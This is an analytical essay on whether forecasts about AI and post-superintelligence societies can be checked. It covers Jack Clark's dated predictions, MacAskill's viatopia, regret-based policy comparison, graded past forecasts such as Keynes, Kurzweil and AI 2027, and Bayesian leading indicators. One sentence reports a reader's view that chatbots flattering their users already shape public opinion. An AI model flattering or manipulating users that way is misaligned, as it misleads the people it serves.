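A list of separate predictions avoids much of the trouble with long stories, because people can score each prediction on its own. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave such a list in a lecture at Oxford on 20 May 2026. His predictions (Clark 2026, *Import AI 458*) concern both the world and his own life. None had come due by early October 2026, and the first two will come due in November.

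| Due | Prediction | Does the wording allow a verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | AI is good enough at biology to be "highly relevant" to science and potentially to the spread of bioweapons. | Hardly, because "highly relevant" has no threshold. |
| November 2026 | AI systems manage "some chunks" of Clark's life on their own. | Only Clark can give one. |
| April 2027 | People and an AI make a discovery that later wins a Nobel Prize. | Yes if it wins, but a "no" may never come. |
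| November 2027 | Autonomous companies have revenues of tens of millions of dollars. | Yes, once somebody defines "autonomous". |
| April 2028 | Two-legged robots begin useful work alongside tradespeople. | Yes, but one robot passing tools might be enough. |
| December 2028 | AI systems can design their successors without human help. | Yes, though the evidence may stay inside a company. |

The November predictions have dates but not much else that a testable claim needs. A supporter could have called the biology prediction true on the day of the lecture. Clark said in May that AI systems already worked for him as "virtual employees", so he could probably have declared the personal prediction true as well. A sceptic might have to wait decades to show that the Nobel prediction was wrong, since Peter Higgs waited almost fifty years for his prize.

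Clark's dates stop at the point when AI begins to design its own successors. He writes that if this happens, anything he might predict "would sound truly crazy". He mentions a machine economy that separates from the human one, large amounts of computing moving into space, and a world where whatever used to take ten years takes one. He gives no date or quantity for most of this. The last item could be tested if he chose an example, such as the time a new drug takes to go from first human trial to approval.

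Clark ends the same newsletter with a short story set before and during what he calls "the Uplift". A couple have their dying daughter put into a long sleep because no one can cure her. Years later, machines cure her, and she wakes, still a child, and laughs at how old her family looks. No evidence could contradict the story, but it is more specific about life after superintelligence than anything on the dated list. It also raises practical questions that the list doesn't, such as whether the law should count her as older or younger than the brother who grew up while she slept.

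## The case for describing only a good next stage

The parents in Jack Clark's story put their daughter to sleep without knowing what sort of world she would wake up in. They only had to know that somebody might cure her later if she was still alive. The philosopher Will MacAskill thinks a society could plan similarly. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, an essay for the research group Forethought, he suggests aiming for a "viatopia", a stage at which society is "on track for a near-best future" even if nobody there can yet say what that future is.

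### A waystation

MacAskill uses two comparisons to show that a good waystation may be easier to recognise than a good destination. A teenager with no idea what to do in life can still know that a good education will keep more careers open, and people lost in the wilderness can climb to higher ground before they know which way to walk.

MacAskill contrasts this approach with two others. Utopians work out what the ideal society looks like and try to build it. Ideal societies since Plato's *Republic* have tended to look grim to later readers, and MacAskill expects that ours would too. Protopians, a name he takes from the futurist Kevin Kelly, fix the most urgent problems one by one without aiming for an ideal. Karl Popper recommended much the same method as "piecemeal engineering". MacAskill objects that the transition to superintelligence will bring many huge problems at once, and protopians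 have no way to rank them. Curing diseases and negotiating treaties are both urgent, for example, but someone focused on cures will speed AI up, while someone who wants time for treaties will slow it down.

Some features of a viatopia would help a society whatever it was aiming for. MacAskill models them on what the philosopher John Rawls called primary goods, such as health and freedom of thought, which rational people want whatever their other goals. For a society, he suggests material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. Other features help a society decide what to aim for. It should keep a wide variety of futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and let better arguments prevail over time. It should also be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

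The list is provisional and lacks the dates and sums in *AI 2040: Plan A*. One way to fill it in is the "long reflection", which MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed earlier. Society would first make itself safe from catastrophe and then debate what a good life is. MacAskill now thinks this stage might be short, because superintelligent help could speed up the debate.

Forethought also formally defines a viatopia as any society whose expected value is at least 0.5, where the best feasible outcome has a value of 1. The best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. A society with a 60% chance of that outcome and a 40% chance of extinction, valued at 0, has an expected value of 0.6, so it qualifies. If the 40% is instead a chance of permanent tyranny, valued at −1, the expected value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the society doesn't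 qualify.

The formula doesn't quite match the verbal definition. Under the formula, a society would qualify even if it were certain to end up exactly half as well off as it could have been, with no chance of a near-best future and no choices left. The formula also uses the probabilities that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign, which nobody can look up, so "This society is a viatopia" is not a testable claim. Claims about some of a viatopia's ingredients could be testable, for example that no single company will own more than a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity in January 2035.

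### Directions without a destination

In an earlier proposal, *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn describe even less. They ask how the prospect of superintelligence should change what people of many different views already want, without defending one political ideal or describing a final society.

Bostrom and colleagues look for a fairly simple rule that takes the weight a voter gives to economic equality today and yields the weight the voter should give it in the special circumstances superintelligence would create. If the rule is to add some positive amount to today's weight, a socialist and a libertarian should both care more about equality than they do now, though they will still disagree. Bostrom and colleagues call this a "vector field" approach, because a vector field assigns an arrow to every point, as a wind map does.

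One proposed desideratum, or desirable quality of policy, is universal benefit. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the risk if someone built a superintelligence, so anyone who cares about fairness should want her to share in the gains.

Another idea is "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a very small quantity. In a rich enough world, a tiny fraction of resources could satisfy many values that people now neglect because of the cost. Whether the people in charge cared about others at all would then matter more than whether they were very generous. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that giving 7.6 billion people $40,000 a year from 5% of world output would require output of about $6,000 trillion, which is 50 to 75 times its 2017 level. That is roughly six doublings. World output per person doubled about every 35 years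 over the past century, so at that pace six doublings would take some 210 years. At the 18% annual growth in Korinek and Suh's model, they would take about 25 years.

The desideratum on population concerns digital minds, which could copy themselves quickly. If each copy had a vote, a party could win an election by making more copies of its supporters. A democracy would have to deny equal votes to some persons, restrict the creation of new ones, or accept that votes go to whoever can pay for the most copies. Bostrom and colleagues want societies to coordinate these choices with enough foresight to avoid both mass poverty and the erosion of democracy.

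These desiderata show which direction policy should move in, but not how far. The full list includes both speedy AI progress and a generally cautious approach, and both institutional continuity and the capacity to impose global decisions quickly. When two of them conflict, a government has to know how much each one matters. MacAskill finds this same ranking problem in protopianism.

### Comparing policies without probabilities

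Robust decision-making is a more formal way to compare policies when nobody can agree on a forecast. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study, stop asking what the long-term future will bring and ask which actions today would serve our long-term interests. (The Popper here is Steven, not Karl.) They use a computer to run each policy through hundreds to millions of possible futures and calculate its regret in each:

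regret of a policy in a future = best score that any available policy gets in that future − score of this policy

The simplest way to use regret is a rule from the statistician L. J. Savage. Under this rule, you find each policy's largest regret in any future, then choose the policy for which it is smallest. The rule needs no probabilities. In the table below, invented scores out of 100 show how well three policies protect people's incomes, with the regret in brackets.

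| Policy | Wages keep rising | Robots lag 15 years behind office software | Machines soon do every job | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain displaced workers | 80 (0) | 90 (0) | 10 (70) | 70 |
| Pay a permanent basic income | 50 (30) | 60 (30) | 80 (0) | 30 |
| Build a public fund that pays out if wages fall | 75 (5) | 70 (20) | 65 (15) | 20 |

The fund is not the best policy in any of the three futures, but it is never more than 20 points behind the best, so Savage's rule selects it.

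Leaving out probabilities can lead to the wrong choice of policy. Suppose someone gives the third future a probability *p* and splits the rest equally between the other two. The fund then has the highest expected score only if *p* is between about 19% and 54%. Retraining is better below that range, and the basic income is better above it. Someone confident that *p* is 5% would be wrong to follow Savage's rule. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, treat such thresholds as a result in their own right. Decision-makers ask what they would have to believe to prefer a different policy, instead of first agreeing on a forecast. For example, two officials who put *p* at 25% and 50% can both vote for the fund.

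More strangely, adding an option that Savage's rule rejects can change which of the other options it selects. Suppose a fourth policy, such as nationalising every AI company at once, scores 100 if machines soon do every job and 0 otherwise. Its worst regret is 90, so the rule rejects it. But it raises the best score in the third future from 80 to 100, which increases the fund's worst regret to 35 and leaves the basic income's at 30. The rule therefore switches from the fund to the basic income.

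Savage knew that his rule had faults. For example, an unlikely disaster can dominate the choice. Lempert and colleagues therefore look for policies with small regret across a wide range of futures and under different people's values, rather than applying the rule mechanically. They then search for the futures in which the favoured policy fails. Policies that do well on this test often adapt to new information, as the fund does when it waits to see what happens to wages.

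A Southern California water agency's plan shows how much adapting can help. RAND tested the 2005 plan, which ran to 2030, in 200 cases with different assumptions about factors such as rainfall and the price of imported water. In nearly 120 of them, costs were at least 20% above the agency's best estimate. RAND then kept the same near-term actions but added a check every five years, with corrective action if supply fell too far behind demand. Lempert and colleagues report that this cut the number of expensive cases to about 30, without any new information about the future climate.

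This is good evidence that people can plan well without an agreed forecast, but the agency had a computer model that turned assumptions about rainfall into costs. Nobody has a comparable model that turns assumptions about AI into estimates of how well people would live, so the scores in the table above had to be invented. The table also can't include a future nobody has thought of. Lempert and colleagues consider too narrow a set of futures the method's greatest weakness, and would rather include some impossible futures than omit an important one. The method therefore needs many rough descriptions of the later society instead of a single accurate one.

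### On track to where?

Probably no one can know that a society is on track without some idea of where the track leads. A teenager can trust that education will help because millions of adults have used theirs. A Crow parent in 1850 could have been just as confident that riding and courage would serve a boy well whatever he did later, but would have been partly wrong within forty years. People looking out from a hilltop also know roughly what they are looking for, such as a river or a road.

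MacAskill's own work strengthens this objection. He argues elsewhere that the best possible future is probably a very narrow target, according to Brobin's (2026) *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*. Suppose that only one in every thousand reachable futures is near-best and the rest are worth nothing. A society that drifted at random would have a 0.1% chance of success, so to count as a viatopia it would have to steer well enough to raise that chance 500-fold, to 50%. Keeping many futures open would achieve very little unless people could recognise a near-best future when they got close to one, and MacAskill assumes in his list that reflection and good arguments will enable them to.

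One reader of the essay suggested that society should never settle on an answer and always stay open to becoming something better. This is compatible with MacAskill's definition, because he counts the whole history of a society as its outcome, and the best history might never reach a final state. But people would still have to tell whether a change was an improvement.

People can sometimes compare two situations without knowing which final outcome is best. If a society can reach every outcome from situation A that it could reach from situation B, and others too, then A is at least as good as B, provided that waiting loses nothing and people later choose well. Suppose a society must choose between two permanent constitutions, one worth 100 and the other 0, and nobody can yet tell which is which. Choosing today has an expected value of 50. If waiting loses 10 units of value and people later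 choose correctly 90% of the time, waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80, so people can see that waiting is better without describing either constitution.

The argument for waiting assumes that later people will be better judges, which they might not be if AI systems have changed what people want in the meantime. It also assumes that the choice will remain open. If there is a 40% chance that a small group seizes power during the wait and imposes something worth 0, waiting is worth only 0.6 × 90 − 10 = 44, and choosing today would be better.

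So the reply works only while people can still prevent lock-in, a state that is very hard to reverse. Policy analysts already give governments similar advice. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to prioritize avoiding strategic disaster, whatever course AI takes, and keeping as many long-term options open as possible.

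### Which decisions can wait

Another reader of MacAskill's essay asked whether a safe superintelligence would be much better than humans at answering these questions. MacAskill and Moorhouse address that suggestion in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* and agree that some work can wait, such as searching for new drugs by hand, which makes less sense if AI will soon do it far faster. They also expect nanotechnology and tools for reshaping human preferences to come late, and see limited value in preparing for them now.

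Other problems may arise before anyone has a superintelligence to consult. A group could use AI of intermediate ability to take over a country. Once that group also controlled the later, more capable systems, nobody else could use those systems to restore the balance of power, so MacAskill and Moorhouse want limits on concentrated power in place early.

Some opportunities to solve a problem disappear before the problem arrives. The United States and China could agree now that whichever of them gets superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Once one of them has it, that country will have little reason to sign. MacAskill and Moorhouse think both would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. The expected share is the same, so this holds only if each extra unit of power is worth less to them than the one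 before. That seems likely for most citizens but less certain for a leader who wants to dominate.

Ownership of space may be the clearest case of possible lock-in. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a star system could be much easier to defend than to attack, so its first owners might keep it indefinitely. They suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for the time being. Countries could agree to this without knowing how best to divide up the galaxy, but they would have to do so before the first launch. Postponing that decision therefore requires a treaty, and the last significant agreement on outer space has stood effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years.

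A legislature can't stay neutral on digital minds by waiting. If it gives them the vote and later regrets doing so, they can vote to keep it, and by then copying may have made them the majority. If it gives them no protection and they can suffer, their owners may mistreat billions of them before anyone settles the question. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose research now into which rights would be desirable and under what conditions, and that research has to describe, at least in part, the society those minds would live in.

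## How earlier forecasts of transformed societies turned out

Some descriptions of future societies are now old enough to check. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes published *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, an essay about life in 2030. He expected the standard of life in "progressive countries" to be four to eight times as high by then as it was in 1930. He also thought so little work would remain that people would have to share it, in "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week".

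### The income came but the leisure didn't

The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that output per person rose about 4.4-fold in Britain between 1930 and 2008, and about fivefold in the United States. Both countries had therefore reached Keynes's range 22 years early. The range was wide and required growth of only 1.4% to 2.1% a year, roughly what the United States had managed since 1870. Still, Keynes was fairly bold to forecast that this growth would continue, because he did so at the start of a depression.

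The working week has shortened much less than Keynes forecast. Full-time workers in Britain worked around 48 hours a week in 1930 and work around 37 now, a fall of about a quarter. His figure implied a fall of more than two-thirds.

People could have afforded the fifteen-hour week that Keynes predicted. If output per person rose 4.4-fold while the week shrank from 48 hours to 37, an hour of work now produces about 4.4 × 48/37 ≈ 5.7 times as much (assuming that the same share of people work). Earning the average income of 1930 would then take 48/5.7 ≈ 8.4 hours a week, and fifteen hours would bring in nearly 1.8 times that income. Keynes was right that people would be able to work so little, but wrong that they would choose to. The likely reason is the desire to be better off than the neighbours, which he distinguished from needs that don't depend on what the neighbours have. He wrote that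 this desire may be insatiable, but gave it very little weight in his forecast.

Forecasts of income may have turned out better than forecasts of working hours because many different discoveries raised income, as they did life expectancy, while hours depended on what workers wanted and what employers and governments would agree to. A general rule that aggregates are easier to foresee than ways of life wouldn't explain the difference, since average working hours are also an aggregate.

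Even this forecast can be graded in more than one way. A lenient grader could count working hours over a lifetime, since people now spend much longer in school and retirement. A strict grader could declare the broader forecast void because its conditions weren't met. Keynes said the economic problem might be solved within a century "assuming no important wars and no important increase in population". A world war began nine years after he wrote, and the world's population has roughly quadrupled since then.

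### Long-range forecasts that somebody scored

One essay is weak evidence, especially one that people remember because it was striking. In *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser searched more systematically for forecasts of ten years or more that someone had later checked. He concluded that these forecasts couldn't show how well people predict that far ahead. Most forecasters had given no probabilities, and many had used wording so vague that a grader would have to guess what they meant. Studies also seldom measured how hard the predictions were, and even an unskilled forecaster can score well by making safe predictions.

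In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Richard Albright asked a panel of experts which ones had arrived. The panel judged that fewer than half of the 100 had, but that about 80% of those in computing and communications had. Steadily falling costs presumably made these easier to forecast, because Kahn and Wiener could extend a trend instead of guessing at breakthroughs.

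In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Philip Tetlock, Christopher Karvetski and colleagues scored expert forecasts from 1988 and 1997 against what happened. The experts had given probabilities that particular countries would acquire nuclear weapons or that their borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years.

Scores on such questions look better than they should, because borders rarely move. Suppose that 5% of countries will see a change. Someone who knows nothing else and answers 5% every time gets an average Brier score of

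0.05 × (0.95)² + 0.95 × (0.05)² ≈ 0.048

That score is far better than the 0.25 for answering 50% to every question, but it takes no insight into any particular country. So Tetlock and colleagues compared specialists with experts from other fields who answered the same questions. The specialists did better on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also fell faster with time.

This is the most careful evidence on 25-year forecasts, and it is mildly encouraging because knowing more helped forecasters on one subject. However, the researchers chose things that change slowly, to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right, and most people who expect superintelligence expect it to bring rapid change.

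### Why graders of Kurzweil disagree

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil described the years 2009 and 2019 in the present tense. In a 2010 essay, he graded his own 147 predictions for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. Counting the essentially correct ones as correct, he got 86% right.

The researcher Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to grade Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, and their marks were well below those Kurzweil had given himself. For *Assessing Kurzweil Predictions About 2019* (2020), Armstrong gave 105 statements to 34 volunteers, who rated more than half of the statements plainly false. Kurzweil's twenty-year predictions did considerably worse than the ten-year ones from the same book, although the twenty-year predictions were also bolder.

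Self-interest may explain part of the gap between Kurzweil's grades and the volunteers', but the wording also leaves room for honest disagreement. Kurzweil wrote that in 2009 people would create most text with dictation software, "but keyboards are still used". A grader could count that as one false prediction, or as a false one about dictation and a true one about keyboards that nobody in 1999 doubted. Kurzweil also used "essentially correct" for predictions that he expected to come true a year or two late, which a grader who was strict about dates would mark wrong.

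### A story about 2026, written in 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. It tells a story about AI year by year from 2022. He had intended to continue to AGI and beyond but "chickened out", as he wrote in an introduction to *AI 2027* that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum. The part he didn't publish would have been the most relevant to society after superintelligence.

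*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 claims from the first three years of the story:

| Year described | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |

The percentages are rough, because the grader spent about an hour on this, relied mostly on intuition and a few quick searches, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. The grader also rated each claim's difficulty from 1 to 5. Every claim marked wrong had a difficulty of at least 3, meaning that it went beyond what experts generally believed in 2021.

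One of his most impressive correct predictions shows how much a score can depend on the grader. He predicted that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The grader first compared this with a model that used 3.5 × 10²⁴, which made the prediction 14 times too high. A reader suggested using xAI's Grok-2 instead, which used 3 × 10²⁵, and this put the prediction off by less than a factor of two. The grader also asked an AI model, o3-mini, to score the claims without web access. On a scale from 0 to 2, its scores differed from the human grader's by 0.75 on average.

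For comparison, the research group Arb had graded the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov on the same scale, and he averaged 0.82. Kokotajlo averages 1.34 based on the verdicts in the table (the grader's own figure is 1.43). Asimov was predicting an average of 36 years ahead, so the difference in scores is weak evidence about how distance affects accuracy, and even weaker evidence about the forecasters' talent.

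Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, writes that a reader who didn't check the date might take the 2021 story for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years". Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so he is hardly a neutral judge. Kokotajlo went through the story himself in an interview with Clara Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had expected AI agents that use a computer by 2025 and useful AI assistants in 2026, and he thinks he was right about both. He was wrong about how agents would come about. He imagined companies training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used coding, mathematics and web research. (Playing video games turned out to be expensive for a language model and wouldn't have earned much.)

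His biggest miss was a social forecast that AI propaganda would become so common and effective that American liberals and conservatives would be using separate internets by 2026. Instead, Elon Musk bought Twitter, and plenty of people on the left stayed. Kokotajlo thinks he may have extended a trend from 2021, when technology companies' moderation seemed to favour the left, and that the trend stopped because the politics changed. He also expected new chip factories to relieve the chip shortage by 2024. According to the 2025 grading, seven opened between 2022 and 2024, but none could make the most advanced chips.

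Keynes made a similar mistake about leisure. Kokotajlo did well on what machines would be able to do and badly on what people would do with them, and the outside grader, who skimmed the list, had the same impression. But social claims are also harder to grade. Kokotajlo told Collier that AI propaganda might be having exactly as large an effect as he had predicted without anyone noticing, or almost no effect. The people who run bot farms don't publish their results. One reader of the interview thinks he was right, because chatbots that flatter their users and feeds that choose what people see already shape opinion. If nobody can measure the outcome, a low score may only mean that the grader saw no evidence.

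### How fast is *AI 2027* coming true?

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, measures how fast events are progressing relative to the scenario's timeline, rather than marking each prediction right or wrong. If something the scenario puts 6 months away takes 12, the pace is 50%. The paper puts the overall pace of the measurable predictions at about 65%.

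The group uses this figure to push back the later events in the story. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and has AI research take off at the start of 2027, about 20 months later. At 65% of the pace, that would take 20/0.65 ≈ 31 months, so the takeoff would start around November 2027. Superintelligence would arrive around the middle of 2029 instead of by the end of 2027.

The 65% is an average of very different results. The group had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, more than the story's $18 billion. The length of coding task that AI can handle grew at 104% of the pace in the group's forecasting model, but at 66% of the pace in its published graph, which contained an error.

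The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. The mean across all 15 is 75%, but 7 of them concern computing power. The group preferred to average by category so that its success in predicting data centres wouldn't dominate the result.

A critic at Second Thoughts argued that the 65% mostly reflects measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which are weak evidence of what AI does in the real world. Using the group's own estimates, the critic put the pace at only 17% for "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up AI research. A reply pointed out that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the story's forecast, and that customers don't pay for benchmark scores. Revenue is evidence of real-world use, but it can't show whether AI is speeding up research as the story requires.

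In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70–90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% for his own forecast. Part of the improvement may come from a change in which predictions were counted. The group had dropped its benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one that had gone badly, and its computing predictions for late 2025.

Its biggest error by then was about public opinion. The story expected AI to become much more important to the public, but the survey the group had chosen showed no progress toward that. The group now wonders whether it should have picked a better measure, because AI seems more prominent than a year earlier. In the story's mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government starts to merge its AI companies' research. The group says it would probably have heard if that had happened. The story was about right on the gap between Chinese and American models,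 which it put at six months and one index put at seven.

Pace is a good way to score predictions about a number that keeps rising, such as revenue, because the number can reach the predicted level late, but it is a poor way to score predictions about political decisions. If China's leaders never merge the companies, that prediction is wrong rather than late, and any parts of the story that depend on it may be wrong too.

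### A reversal in November 2026

Three months later, on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the "intelligence explosion" would probably happen in 2027 after all. The main reason was a report on progress inside Anthropic by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

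Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI was progressing about 1.7 times faster, which would put the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now think that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. Lifland's median forecast for such an AI had been about 2030, according to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

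The old forecasts did badly on this evidence. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive one, gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. If METR is right, that forecast has a Brier score of at least (0.04 − 1)² ≈ 0.92, where 1 is the worst possible. One such miss doesn't refute the model, but Lifland and colleagues treat it as a sign that their model was wrong. The 2025 scenario, which they had thought too fast, came closer.

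Not everyone accepts the reversal. Zvi puts the chance of an automated researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thinks that people who changed their minds because of METR should have done so months earlier, since the companies were already saying much the same. If the speed-up was only 1.3-fold, the low end of METR's range, the claim would be considerably weaker, because AI can't have caused more than all of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely confirmed METR's findings but objects to what people infer from them. METR's report is about automating AI research. Many who expect superintelligence to take longer accept that this may happen soon, but doubt that a machine that excels at AI research will quickly excel at everything else, because it may lack data from other fields.

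In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI and Google data to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than *AI 2027* predicted. He writes that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October. His article makes little use of Anthropic's data because Anthropic hasn't released comparable figures. Naam and METR are therefore mostly describing different companies with different measures, so both could be right.

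How far the forecast dates moved matters more than who wins this argument to a reader deciding how much to trust such forecasts. A commenter on the forum copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* had asked, in effect, whether large changes in the group's dates would come with plenty of warning. In November, Lifland's median moved by about three years, mainly because of a single report.

### Experts who expected too little

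Most other forecasters were more cautious than Kokotajlo, and their forecasts about AI benchmarks were often less accurate. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists in various risks and for "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on short-range questions. It published the early results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on several standard tests of mathematics and knowledge.

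So a good record on elections and wars doesn't necessarily carry over to a technology that is improving fast. But adjusting every AI forecast upwards would be a mistake. In a survey about 2025 that the AI Futures Project cites, forecasters expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to be 88% by the end of the year, and it was 81%. The same forecasters, however, underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half. *2025 in AI predictions* includes one person's forecast of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, on which the best model scored 37.2%.

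A forecast can also get most of its trends right and fail because of one. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when transformative AI would arrive did well on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become. But she assumed that better algorithms would make AI training about 30% more efficient each year. The real figure was about 200%, according to a retrospective by Scott Alexander quoted in the same forum discussion. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a gain of about 3.7 times (1.3⁵) and 200% a year to 243 times (3⁵), a difference of about 65-fold. Cotra had said that she was least sure about this number. It also depended most on what researchers would discover, which Popper would have expected to be hard to predict.

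### Where the record stops

Every forecast graded so far concerns a society still run by people. *AI 2027* has been graded only on the period it treats as easier to predict. For 2025 and 2026, it mostly extends existing trends in a straight line. After that, it expects AI to start speeding up AI research, which it calls "inherently much less predictable", and says events in 2027 might go up to five times faster or slower than in the story. Kokotajlo told Collier that *AI 2027* covers fewer years than his 2021 story but more technological changes. Its chapters on daily life after superintelligence come later still, so progress at 65% or 75% of the predicted pace is no evidence about how many people will live on a basic income.

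The older forecasts can help with those chapters only by analogy, and how well the analogy holds depends on who makes the decisions. Musk's claim that work will become optional is close to Keynes's, and Keynes's mistake is a good reason to doubt that people will stop working merely because they can afford to. But the generations Keynes wrote about went on working in jobs that still paid. If wages collapse, as they do in Korinek and Suh's model when machines take over every task, most people won't get to choose between more leisure and more income, and how they live will depend on what owners, governments or the machines decide to give them. Tetlock and colleagues could score forecasts of what governments do, but no one has a comparable set of forecasts about what a superintelligence would do with an economy it controlled.

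## What can be tested before superintelligence arrives

A claim about life in 2050 can be tested in 2027 only if it implies something about 2027. Professional forecasters rarely state such implications. Most of the methods that Sarma and colleagues reviewed, such as expert surveys and trend extrapolation, forecast AI's capabilities rather than its effects on society.

In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but put the full automation of labour at 2116. Some of that gap probably comes from the wording of the questions. Even so, if machines reached the first milestone in 2047, we would have learned very little about whether the 2116 forecast was right.

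### Signs that arrive early

A leading indicator is something people can observe now that is more likely if a given claim about the later society is true. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which it should change someone's mind. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI will replace most office workers by 2040. She has picked a sign that would appear 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. If the sign appears, her new probability should be

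(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63%

If the sign doesn't appear, the same rule gives 0.06 / 0.62, or about 10%. A second sign of the same quality would raise her estimate from 63% to 87%, provided it isn't the first sign measured again.

The hard part is finding a sign for which anyone knows the 80% and the 20%. Doctors know such figures for a blood test because laboratories have run it on thousands of patients whose diagnosis later became clear. No society has gone through superintelligence yet, so there are no known outcomes from which to calculate these figures.

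Employment among young office workers is one example. Karger and colleagues report that the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. By August 2026 they put the gap at 19%. Other researchers found a similar fall in Denmark, but it was not strongly linked to which firms had adopted AI. UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency, reports that two of Anthropic's own economists found no systematic rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations since late 2022, although firms were hiring young specialists more slowly. So the fall might have happened anyway, perhaps because firms had hired too many people during the pandemic. If the fall was 80% likely given the claim and 60% likely otherwise, Bayes' rule raises the forecaster's probability for the claim only from 30% to 36%.

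Tao Lin's forecast that human employment will disappear is even harder to test this way. He expects a delay but hasn't put a limit on it, so low unemployment is almost as likely if he is right as if he is wrong.

A better sign might be how quickly firms start using what AI can already do. According to UNIAN, language models could in theory help with 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, but people used them for only 33%. If that gap closed within two years, it would be evidence for fast replacement, though nobody knows how strong. Anthropic has published an economic model that projects wages, unemployment and labour's share of income up to 2030 under different assumptions. Readers can compare new figures with these projections to see which assumptions fit best. But Anthropic doesn't assign probabilities to its scenarios, so anyone using Bayes' rule has to guess them.

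Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners name in advance the triggers for rethinking their assumptions, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. Naming a trigger early makes it harder to decide afterwards that it never mattered. Both examples concern capability, but a trigger could also be social, such as a three-point fall in US employment in one year without a recession.

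### Working back from a distant question

The Forecasting Research Institute has a method called conditional trees for finding informative signs. Its researchers start from a distant outcome and ask experts which nearer events would most change their minds about it. Each event becomes a fork in the tree. Forecasters then estimate how likely each branch is, and how likely the outcome would be if that branch happened.

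The sign in the example above would make a good fork because learning whether it appears would move her forecast by about 25 percentage points on average. It has a 38% chance of appearing, which would raise the forecast to 63%, and a 62% chance of not appearing, which would lower it to 10%. The weighted average is 0.38 × 63% + 0.62 × 10% ≈ 30%, which matches her starting forecast, as it must if her numbers are consistent. If another question would only move her forecast to 28% or 32%, forecasters could answer it perfectly and still learn almost nothing about office workers in 2040.

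Only forecasts about the near forks will be scored against events. If one of those forks resolves in 2028, forecasters get a Brier score for it, but the 63% remains an unchecked judgement. The tree still constrains forecasters somewhat, because one who gave 63% if the sign appeared, then saw it appear and still said 30%, would have to explain the difference.

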